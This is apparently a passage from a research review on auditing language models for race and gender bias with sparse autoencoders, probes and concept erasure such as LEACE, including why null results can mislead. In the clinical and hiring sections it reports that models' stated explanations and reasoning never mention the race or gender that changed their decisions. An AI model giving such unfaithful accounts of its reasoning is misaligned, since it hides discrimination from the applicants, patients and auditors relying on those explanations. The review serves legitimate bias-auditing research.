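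In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. When they ablated the latent for "short", the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply. After they removed only the "starts with S" component from that latent, ablating it no longer had this effect, so the "short" latent had absorbed the missing information. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

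These tests used first letters rather than protected attributes, but gender has the same structure, because "women's college" implies "woman". A dictionary might have a latent that appears to mean "female" and activates on most women's CVs, but stays off when a more specific latent for women's colleges is active. An auditor who ablates the general latent would leave gender information intact in CVs that mention those colleges.

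### Differences between training runs

An SAE starts training from random numbers, and different starting numbers produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random starting numbers. They counted a latent as shared if its best match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents in Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents. The latents that activated least often were the least likely to reappear. Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses some interpretable concepts that another would find.

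Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This higher figure is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that runs agree more in smaller models and smaller dictionaries. The unstable latents, those that reappeared in 5% of runs or fewer, had little effect on the model's predictions, and removing them did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Although the individual latents differed between runs, together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so the information is often still there but divided up differently in each run.

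This is a good reason to search groups of latents as well as single ones. But auditors may not be able to ignore the unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effects on predictions across general text, and a direction that barely affects those predictions could still shift interview rates by two or three percentage points.

### Misleading labels and silent latents

Even if the dictionary contains a latent for gender, an auditor who searches the labels needs that latent's label to be right to find it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that an automatic label depends entirely on the passages that activate the latent, not on how the latent affects the model's output. If those passages come from general web text, the label may also be wrong for CVs, and researchers have found the same problem with clinical text.

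Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that identified Italian examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor who searched the labels for nationality would have missed it.

A latent with the right label can also fail to activate on text that it should match. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took passages that activated a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new passages that also activated it, which they call the latent's sensitivity. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, of the 1,347 tested latents with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not explain the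 failures, since human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the failed ones indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

Most latents did well on this test, but average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages latents that activated too rarely to supply 15 examples or that stopped activating when the examples were shortened. These latents made up 79% of the largest dictionaries, and they are the ones an auditor might worry about most.

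Low sensitivity, where a latent fails to activate on some of the relevant text, can make a responsible direction look less important than it is. If a gap of 4 percentage points depends on a concept whose latent activates on only half the relevant CVs, ablating the latent might close about 2 points of the gap. Sensitivity can fall further when the language changes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99 but did not activate on the French translation.

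An auditor who finds a suitable latent may still reject it after a steering test. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. If steering a gender latent has no effect on interviews, the auditor may have used the wrong strength.

### Comparing SAEs with simpler methods

These faults matter more in practice if they stop SAEs from finding concepts that researchers know are there. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. For each task, they trained a classifier on the latents in Gemma-2-9B whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared this classifier with logistic regression and four other standard methods that used the raw activations.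 They then selected the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and measured it on new data. Adding SAE classifiers to the options slightly lowered the average result. In a direct comparison on the model's final token, the SAE classifiers won on only 2.2% of the datasets.

Researchers expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do better than standard methods when data were scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled, but found no average improvement in any of these conditions. An SAE classifier that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text beat the standard methods on 19.6% of the datasets it was tried on, but this fell to 8.7% once those methods could also combine information from several tokens.

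Smith and colleagues had similar results with harmful requests. No single latent separated harmful requests from harmless ones, even in the training set. A combination of about 20 latents did, but it performed worse than the linear probe on new kinds of request. Partly because of these results, the team gave less priority to basic research on SAEs. They suggest several explanations, including that "harmful intent" is not one of the model's own concepts and that the dictionary is missing some of its components. An auditor who finds no latent for gender would not know which of these explanations applies either.

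An auditor also can't defend a null result by pointing out that the dictionary scored well on standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which they fixed some of the parts at random values or kept them close to their starting values. If the tests measured how well an SAE had learned the model's concepts, these versions should have done much worse than fully trained SAEs. Instead, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability of their latents, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying text with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. The most restricted versions did fall well behind on reconstruction, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

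### Newer dictionary methods

Some of these faults are becoming less serious. Matryoshka SAEs train a series of nested dictionaries, and the smallest has to work on its own. This encourages the SAE to keep general concepts as well as specific ones. Smith and colleagues thought this design had made substantial progress on absorption, but Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also falls as they get larger.

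Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary sparse autoencoder and was more stable. But this procedure drops latents that rarely reappear, which also tend to activate rarely, so an auditor looking for a rare concept might do better to search the whole pool.

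In *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues argue that part of the problem is the SAE's encoder, which estimates the strengths of all the latents in a single step. Their more thorough redesign, ConSDL, instead finds the best strengths for each activation through repeated small corrections, then updates the dictionary. In 16 artificial settings, it recovered the true features almost perfectly, even when some were much rarer than others and ordinary SAEs failed. On real activations from two language models and two image models, the similarity between matched latents from different runs averaged 0.84, which was 17.6% above the average for six kinds of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them.

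If these results hold for larger models, a rare concept would be much more likely to get a latent, and a search's result would depend less on which training run the auditor used. But the language models tested were GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M, which are much smaller than anything a company would use to screen applicants. The method also needs more computation. When Choi and colleagues repeated the 113 classification tasks using the single best latent, ConSDL scored 0.73 and 0.74 on the two models, about the same as ordinary SAEs.

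### Contrast sets, layers and tokens

Linear probes and differences of group means don't use a dictionary, and linear probes did better than SAEs in the comparisons above. Both methods depend on a contrast set, the labelled examples that define what the method searches for. The difference of means captures every difference between the two sets of examples, including any the auditor didn't intend.

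Suppose most of the women's CVs in the contrast set are from nurses and most of the men's are from engineers. The difference of means is then

v = g + c

where g is the difference due to gender and c the difference due to occupation. If c is at right angles to g and twice as long, the cosine of the angle between v and g is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Ablating v reduces a difference along the gender direction by the square of this cosine, which is only 20%. The other 80% remains, and the auditor may conclude that gender has little to do with the model's decisions.

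This kind of mixture is easy to create by accident. Smith and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from two existing datasets and later noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. A latent for question marks was among the best at telling the sets apart. Kantamneni and colleagues used a dataset of human and AI writing in which the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82.

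Using pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name removes the influence of occupation, but the resulting direction may represent gender only as names convey it. If the model also infers gender from a women's sports team or a gap in employment, and represents those clues differently, the direction will miss part of what the model uses. More varied pairs cover more of the concept but also introduce more accidental differences. Testing the direction on a different kind of text, as Karvonen and Marks did when they moved from synthetic scenarios to real CVs, gives some protection against both problems.

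The choice of layer matters because the model moves and transforms information from one layer to the next. Early layers may represent gender only at the applicant's name, while later ones may have combined it with other information into a general impression of the candidate. Smith and colleagues got their best results at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, as did Kantamneni and colleagues, but they were looking for other concepts, so an auditor has no reason to assume that layer 20 is best for gender. Searching every layer avoids having to guess but requires more tests.

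The choice of token can have an even larger effect. Suppose a CV has 800 tokens and the activations differ between men and women only at the two tokens of the name. Averaging over the whole CV makes the difference 400 times smaller. A probe at the name would easily detect the difference, but would mostly confirm that the model distinguishes women's names from men's. The final token, where the model produces its answer, is closer to the decision, but a probe there will miss gender if the model has already converted gender into a lower score. Smith and colleagues got good results at the marker that ends the user's turn, probably because the model had gathered the relevant information there. They also got good results by taking the highest value across all tokens.

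A supervised search can miss a direction even with perfect labels. A small contrast set makes this more likely because it makes the estimated direction noisier.

### Attributes nobody thought to look for

All these methods can find only what someone thinks to look for. An auditor in the United States might check race, gender and age but would be unlikely to check whether a surname sounds upper-class in Chile, although most of the models in Abdullah X's study made that association. Auditors would also need to check combinations of attributes, because a model might disadvantage older women without disadvantaging older people or women in general. Ten attributes form 45 pairs and 120 triples.

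The strongest argument for using SAEs here is that they produce a list of latents before anyone has chosen an attribute. An auditor can compare the CVs that the model accepts with those it rejects, see which latents differ most, and read their labels with no particular group in mind. Smith and colleagues found the question marks in their data this way, and they doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data by hand.

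Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed not to match many of the labels, and when they read the sentences, they found that the labels were often wrong. They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the official label in 25% of cases. Where the two differed, the latent matched the majority verdict more often than logistic regression did.

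Simpler methods can make some of the same discoveries as SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences in CoLA. When they ran their classifier for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed the flaw in that dataset too. An SAE has the advantage of separating influences that a single classifier would combine, and public tools already label the latents in many SAEs. But a latent labelled as evening classes or career breaks would look harmless unless the auditor knew which applicants were more likely to have taken them.

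## What did searches of models known to be biased find?

When a search finds nothing, either the model has no bias or the search missed the cause of the bias. Researchers can rule out the first explanation by searching a model they have already shown to produce biased outputs. Several studies have done this, with very different results.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, removed race latents from two models that answered differently for Black and White patients, but most of the difference remained. Alam silenced the attention heads that a published method identifies as the source of unfair answers, but the unfair answers were no less frequent. Karvonen and Marks neutralised one direction for race and one for gender at every layer, and a large gap in hiring decisions almost disappeared. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness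 and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, removed some of the racial bias in university admissions decisions by editing a representation of race, but the same edit failed when they reformatted the prompt.

### Race latents in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace studied two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used public SAEs with about 16,000 latents, trained on a middle layer of each model. To find latents related to race, they ran hospital discharge summaries through the models and recorded each latent's highest value in each summary. They then trained a probe to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, so the probe could seldom rely on an explicit statement.

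In both models, the probe gave the most weight to a latent for African-American identity, which Ahsan and Wallace call the Black latent. On its own, this latent distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It activated on some conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

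The public labels for other latents were often wrong for medical text. A latent labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" activated on heart valve replacements. Another, with a label about highway development, activated on words such as "bypass" in notes about blood flow. A third, with a label about managing stock, activated on administrative tasks such as scheduling and discharge. Ahsan and Wallace had a larger model write new labels based on the clinical notes and used these for the rest of the study.

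Ahsan and Wallace next tested whether the Black latent affects what the models write. They gave each model 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked it to state the patient's race, predict whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain its answer. When they strengthened the Black latent, the share of patients predicted to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a latent for White identity changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The two tests differ slightly because the White latent came from a later layer. The middle layers had no latent for White identity that didn't also respond to phrases such as "white blood cell".

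With the Black latent strengthened, the smaller model's output always stated that the patient was Black, and the larger model's did so 78% of the time. But neither model's explanations ever mentioned race. In one example, the explanation for the new answer cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A doctor reading it would have no reason to suspect that race had changed the prediction.

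Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce bias by removing race latents. They started with a simple task, asking the models to invent patients with conditions that strongly activated the Black latent. The models made far too many of these patients Black. In the smaller model, removing that one latent reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46% for cocaine abuse and from 85% to 52% for gestational hypertension. In the larger model, it reduced the share from 99% to 73% for uterine fibroids. Instructing the models to avoid stereotypes helped less, reducing the shares to 64%, 71% and 84%, respectively.

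The more realistic tasks asked the model to judge from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or to decide whether a patient in pain should receive medication. Ahsan and Wallace prepared two versions of each case, one with a Black patient and one with a White patient. They compared the model's logits for "Yes" and "No", the raw scores that it converts into probabilities:

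d = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

gap = mean d for Black patients − mean d for White patients

All five combinations of task and model had a statistically significant gap. In the smaller model, the gap was 0.15 for cocaine abuse, 0.18 for gestational hypertension and 0.17 for pain medication. In the larger model, it was 0.51 for fibroids and −0.20 for pain medication, so the two models favoured different groups when prescribing pain medication. If the White version of a case has a 50% chance of a yes, a gap of 0.51 means the Black version has about a 62% chance, and a gap of 0.15 means it has about a 54% chance.

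This time, Ahsan and Wallace removed every latent whose new label referred to race or ethnicity (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one). The value of d changed by only 0.01% to 2.9%. This figure measures the change in the answers, not in the gap, so it does not show on its own that the ablation failed. For example, if d is 5.0 for a Black patient and 4.5 for an otherwise identical White patient, an ablation that moves both to 4.75 closes the gap completely. But the two changes are −5% and about +6%, so they almost cancel out on average.

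The gap is therefore the better measure, and it also changed little. It fell by 0.05 for fibroids (about a tenth of the original gap) and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension (about a sixth), and stayed the same in the other three cases. Removing race latents from five layers instead of one worked no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer yes for White patients.

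Changing the patient's stated race had shifted these answers in all five cases, but an auditor who saw only the ablation results might have concluded that race played little part in them. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be fairly localised in simple tasks but spread out and mixed with clinical concepts in realistic ones. If so, removing more latents might reduce the gap, but an auditor would have to decide whether each clinical latent was a proxy for race or carried useful medical information.

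### Attention heads and unfair answers

Alam tested two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with DiffHeads, a method that looks for attention heads that score highly when a model picks one of two social groups (an unfair answer) but not when it declines to choose (a fair one). The models gave unfair answers mainly when the prompt pressured them. On one set of questions, Qwen gave unfair answers 97% of the time when the prompt assigned it a role and asked for a direct answer, but only 18% of the time without the role.

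On 80 new questions that used the role, Qwen's answers were unfair 76% of the time and Llama's 71%. DiffHeads does not fully specify how to calculate the reference direction behind its scores, so Alam tried two versions on each model, each of which selected ten heads. In Qwen, silencing one set raised the rate of unfair answers by 1 percentage point, and silencing the other raised it by 11. In Llama, silencing one set raised the rate by 9 points, which was not statistically significant.

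The other Llama set appeared to lower the rate by 13 points, but 25 of the model's 80 answers could no longer be classified as fair or unfair. Alam took this as a sign of damage to the model and excluded the result. Counting every unclear answer as "not unfair" would have made the damage look even more like a reduction in bias.

Alam also tested whether the scores measure the length of the answers. Declining to choose a group usually takes more words than picking one, so heads that seem to track unfairness might really track short answers. Alam calculated a second score for every head by comparing long answers with short ones, regardless of whether they were fair. The two scores were strongly negatively correlated (−0.95 in Qwen and −0.77 in Llama). Four further checks also suggested that the original scores measure length.

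This evidence was all correlational, and nearly all the short answers were unfair. To separate length from unfairness, Alam asked the same 60 questions with two additional prompts, one requesting a detailed explanation and the other a single short sentence. This produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that the original data lacked. Across all four prompts combined, the scores of the ten selected Qwen heads still fell as answers got longer (a correlation of −0.76). If the heads tracked length, the correlation should also have been clearly negative within each prompt, but the four correlations were −0.68, 0.22, −0.28 and −0.03.

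The correlation of −0.03 is weak evidence by itself because it comes from the short-sentence prompt, where answers averaged ten tokens and varied little in length. The differences between prompts are more convincing because a measure of length could not produce the order of the scores. After Alam adjusted for length and fairness, scores were high for the prompt with the shortest answers and the one with the longest, which averaged about 384 tokens, but low for a prompt whose answers averaged about 165.

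Ruling out length did not establish that the heads track bias. With the short-sentence prompt, scores were strongly correlated with unfairness (0.73), but an answer could only count as unfair if it named a group. Of the 13 fair answers, 12 named no group and said, for example, that a trait was "not determined by gender". As a result, 59 of the 60 answers were either unfair and named a group or fair and named none. A head that only helps the model write the word "women" would therefore get much the same score as one that causes the stereotype. Alam suggests changing how the method collects its data, for instance by using the same prompt for fair and unfair answers or comparing the probabilities of fixed answers.

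As a positive control, Alam reversed the selection and silenced ten heads that scored highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. This turned 8 fair answers unfair in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and no unfair answers became fair. With the alternative scores, which selected mostly different heads, the numbers were 8 and 16, and one unfair answer became fair. The same code, questions and labels can therefore detect the effect of silencing ten heads.

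The control is less informative about whether the scores pick out meaningful heads. Alam also silenced ten random sets of heads in each model, taken from the same layers as the selected ones. One of the Qwen sets damaged the model too badly to use. Of the other nine, three significantly reduced the number of fair answers and two significantly increased it. Two random sets therefore reduced unfair answers in Qwen, while the heads that DiffHeads selected did not. Some of this reduction may also be due to damage to the model. On an earlier set of questions, silencing one random set turned 19 unfair answers fair, but 14 of the new answers were garbled.

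Alam used 60 questions to select heads, compared with 2,516 in the original method, and ran compressed versions of both models. The results are evidence against this way of finding biased heads, but as Alam points out, they do not rule out that attention heads contribute to bias.

### Race and gender directions in hiring

Karvonen and Marks began with models that seemed fair in a simple test. They gave each model real CVs with different names and told it in several ways not to discriminate. All four open models they studied had racial gaps below 2 percentage points.

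The gaps appeared when the prompt became more realistic. Besides the rise in Mistral Small 24B described earlier, adding information about Meta's locations and culture produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed these gaps, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over four wordings of the anti-discrimination instruction, and individual combinations of model, context and wording produced gaps of up to 15 points. An auditor who tried only one wording might therefore have missed a large disparity.

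The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the references to diversity on Meta's website were responsible, but removing them made little difference. Other evidence suggests that training is part of the cause. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after they were trained to follow instructions and human preferences, and found that this training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times larger. Gao and colleagues found that every model in their study released since July 2024 either treated the two races about equally or favoured Black candidates. But these gaps were much smaller, and Llama 3.1 8B's reached 3 points.

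To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks used the race and gender directions they had derived from synthetic scenarios. Their method, affine concept editing, moves each activation to the midpoint between the two groups. For an activation h, it computes

h′ = h − Σ (h·u − b)u, summed over the race and gender directions

b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the mean activations of the two groups that define the direction u, and b is the midpoint between them along that direction. If b were zero, the edit would be ordinary ablation. If the race and gender directions are not at right angles, correcting one also shifts the other slightly. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every token at every layer.

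The racial and gender gaps then fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The tests included the college test described earlier and one for a highly selective job at General Motors, where racial gaps had reached 7.6 points. The college result suggests that the models represent race similarly whether they infer it from a person's name or college.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.10 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 in Gemma-3 12B. In the simple hiring test, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

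In the realistic test, however, Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting the bias, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of such changes, cannot explain the whole 13.5-point increase. Even if the gap between the groups had been 15 points, raising the lower rate to match the higher one would have increased the average by only 7.5 points. The edited model must have become more lenient towards both groups, so part of the race or gender direction probably affected hiring decisions for reasons other than bias.

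As in the clinical study, the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for relevant words and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, in a test where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the name and pronouns changed its decision on 63 CVs, but its reasoning never mentioned this influence. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams because her government experience would transfer to a technology company, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

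### A race representation that did not transfer

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They used two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and invented short applicant profiles in which only the name suggested race. Gemma admitted 62% of university applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. Telling the models not to discriminate often increased the bias or led them to accept or reject almost everyone.

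Instead of a single direction, Nguyen and Tan searched for a subspace, a set of many directions that together represent race. Their method, distributed alignment search, takes two applicants, s and t, and replaces the part of t's activation that lies in the subspace with the matching part of s's activation:

h′(t) = P⊥h(t) + P h(s)

P keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps the rest. The search adjusts the subspace until this swap has the same effect on the model's decision as giving t the name of s. For Gemma, the subspace that reduced bias best had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. In up to 85% of tests, the swap had the same effect as changing the name.

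To reduce the bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's value in this subspace with the average, at one layer and only at the final token. They measured bias by giving each profile a name from each of four racial groups and calculating how much the decisions varied. The resulting score ranges from 0 to 50. In Gemma, it fell from 13.5 to 5.8 for university admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. In Llama, the method reduced bias in admissions by 32% but did not work for hiring.

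They then tested the subspace learned from admissions in three new settings. Editing this subspace reduced Gemma's score on hiring from 7.3 to 2.7, though removing a random subspace reduced it to 4.0. When they presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of prose, the edit made Gemma reject nearly everyone. When the profiles stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced the score from 22.3 to 4.8, but replacing the whole activation with an average worked about as well. In Llama, the edit did not usefully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

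Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and chose synthetic scenarios partly to see whether their directions would transfer to real CVs. The directions may have transferred because the models were larger and might represent race more consistently. Using only one direction per attribute may also have helped, because a subspace that covers a quarter of all dimensions and is trained to reproduce decisions on one prompt could easily pick up details of that prompt.

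### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Where | Task | Effect on bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahsan and Wallace | One race latent | One layer | Inventing a patient | Large reduction |
| Ahsan and Wallace | Seven or nine race latents | One layer, then five | Judging clinical cases | Little or none |
| Alam | Ten attention heads | Several layers | Choosing between groups | No reduction |
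| Nguyen and Tan | A race subspace | One layer, final token | Short invented profiles | Partial reduction, poor transfer |
| Karvonen and Marks | A race and a gender direction | Every layer and token | Real CVs | Nearly complete reduction |

One explanation is that SAE latents capture less of the relevant information than a difference of group means. A latent for African-American identity may represent only explicit mentions of it, while the difference of means includes everything that tends to differ between the groups. The mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann provides some support, since its SAE search found no recognisable race latent but the difference of means could still reverse decisions. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, so changing the name does not by itself explain the result.

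But SAE latents can be used to reduce bias. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked Gemma-2-9B to match professions with races, genders and levels of education, and removed 100 latents per layer. Removing the latents with the largest estimated effect on the answer weakened racial and gender stereotypes, and the model could still recognise the race or gender associated with a name. For education, the same method increased the bias, and removing latents that were merely correlated with the category worked better. Ahsan and Wallace chose their latents by label, so they may have left out some that affected the gap but had no obvious connection to race.

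Differences of means can also do worse than SAEs. *SteerRM* (2026) tested ways to stop formatting from influencing reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. Removing the SAE latents for formatting worked, but removing the average difference between formatted and plain answers reduced accuracy almost to chance. That difference apparently also contained information about the quality of the answers.

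The number of layers edited could also matter, but probably not by itself. Each layer of a language model works only from the activations that the previous layer passes on. If an edit removed all information about race from every token at one layer, later layers could not recover it. Editing more layers helps only if the first edit leaves some of that information in place, which could happen if the few latents edited don't capture all of it. Nguyen and Tan edited only the final token, so later layers could still get information from the applicant's name.

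The choice of layer can also affect the result. In Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment, the difference between the racial groups was largest near the end of the model, but adding it there had little effect on decisions. When they added the same late-layer difference at layer 24, halfway through the model, it turned every approval they tested into a denial. An auditor who tested only a late layer could find a strong representation of race and wrongly conclude that it did not influence the model's decisions.

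Ahsan and Wallace suggest that bias is harder to remove from complex tasks. Their results fit this explanation, since the Black latent had a large effect on invented patients but little effect on clinical judgements. But the two tasks also differ in what the model writes. When inventing a patient, the model writes the patient's race, so removing a latent for African-American identity could just make those words less likely, whereas when judging a clinical case, it reads the patient's race and answers a different question. Complexity also cannot be the whole explanation, because Karvonen and Marks succeeded with real CVs and long descriptions of a company.

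### A test that would separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, researchers could compare the methods on one model with a measured disparity. They would try SAE latents and group-mean directions, each at one layer and at every layer, on a simple and a realistic hiring task. For each of the eight combinations, they would measure how much of the gap in interview rates remains. The model would need to show a gap on the simple task too, or there would be nothing to remove.

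If, at the same layer and on the same task, group-mean directions closed the gap and SAE latents did not, the difference would come from how the two methods capture race. If both methods worked only when applied to every layer, the number of layers would matter more. If SAE latents worked on the simple task but not on the realistic one, that would support Ahsan and Wallace's explanation. The researchers should choose latents both by label and by their effect on the answer, because Shan and Mueller found that the selection method can determine the outcome. They should also remove random directions for comparison, as Nguyen and Tan did.

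Gemma-3 12B would be suitable. Karvonen and Marks have already measured racial and gender gaps in its hiring decisions and largely removed them with group-mean directions. Google has also published SAEs for several of the model's layers, and Tripathy and Buckmann used them in their mortgage study.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for a measured demographic disparity. Tripathy and Buckmann applied both methods to the same prompts, but their model had almost no racial gap, and they added the group difference instead of removing it. *SteerRM* removed both kinds of representation on the same task, but it studied formatting rather than a demographic disparity.

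In an exploratory analysis of their hiring task, Karvonen and Marks ranked SAE latents by their estimated effect on each model's answer in simple tests. Models with more race and gender latents near the top seemed to develop larger gaps when the prompts became realistic. They drew no firm conclusion because they had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis. They also did not test how removing those latents would affect the gaps.

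## Does removing a bias direction remove the bias?

Suppose the auditor does find a gender direction in the screening model. The company's engineers remove it, the auditor repeats the search, and this time it finds nothing. This null result seems stronger than an ordinary one, because the same search has already found gender in this model. But it can follow from the repair itself. If v is the difference between the groups' mean activations and u is the same direction scaled to length one, then ablating u changes the difference to

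v − (v·u)u = 0

Removing the direction guarantees that a second search for a difference of means, on the same CVs and at the same layer, will find nothing, regardless of how the rest of the model uses gender.

### The gender direction in word embeddings

Researchers first ran into this problem with word embeddings. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender association as

bias(w) = w·(he − she)

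where each word stands for its list of numbers, scaled to length one. They then edited the words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse", so that their projection on a gender direction was zero. By this measure, the bias was gone.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether word embeddings still contained gender bias after the gender direction was removed. They took the 500 words with the strongest male associations in the original embeddings and the 500 with the strongest female ones, then used an algorithm to sort the edited versions into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000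 edited words predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

These were the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary words. Still, the classifier could use the remaining numbers to largely recover the one that Bolukbasi and colleagues had deleted.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

One response is to keep removing directions until a linear classifier trained to predict gender from the activations does no better than guessing. Iterative null-space projection does this by training a classifier, removing the direction given by its weights, and repeating with a new classifier trained on what remains.

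Removing a bias by repeatedly deleting directions can take many rounds, and each round may remove useful information too. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used this method to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an older language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. After twenty rounds had removed 360 of those dimensions, a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing.

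Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs only one step. It relies on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant prediction of group membership if and only if the groups have the same mean activation. The proof covers any convex loss, a type of prediction penalty that includes the one minimised in logistic regression. For such a loss, a linear classifier's average penalty is at least as high as it would be if every applicant had their group's mean activation. If the means are equal, every applicant would then get the same prediction, so the classifier can't do better than a constant prediction.

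LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the activations. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions along which the rescaled group means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this removes one dimension, and for the 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions.

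The guarantee is that, at the edited layer and on the data the engineers used to fit the edit, no linear classifier achieves a lower average loss than one that gives every applicant the same prediction.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Suppose an activation has two numbers. Men's activations are (1, 1) or (1, −1), and women's are (−1, 3) or (−1, −3), with all four equally common. The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so LEACE sets the first number to zero. Men are now at (0, 1) or (0, −1), and women at (0, 3) or (0, −3). Both groups average (0, 0), so logistic regression would give everyone a 50% chance of being a woman. But the square of the second number is 1 for every man and 9 for every woman, so a non-linear rule separates the groups perfectly.

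Later layers can apply rules like this. If the next MLP block computes the absolute value of the second number, it gets 1 for men and 3 for women. The means differ again, so a gender direction reappears one layer after the engineers removed it. Belrose and colleagues address this by editing the layers in order and fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have changed. They warn that edits fitted separately to the original model and then applied together may not fully erase the concept.

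Even a linear score can treat the groups differently if the decision uses a cut-off. A screener that interviews everyone whose second number is above 2 would interview half the women and none of the men. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only the groups' average scores, not the share of each group above a given score.

Removing a bias direction can also leave proxies in place. If the edit was fitted to pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, the model may still infer the applicant's demographic group from the rest of the CV.

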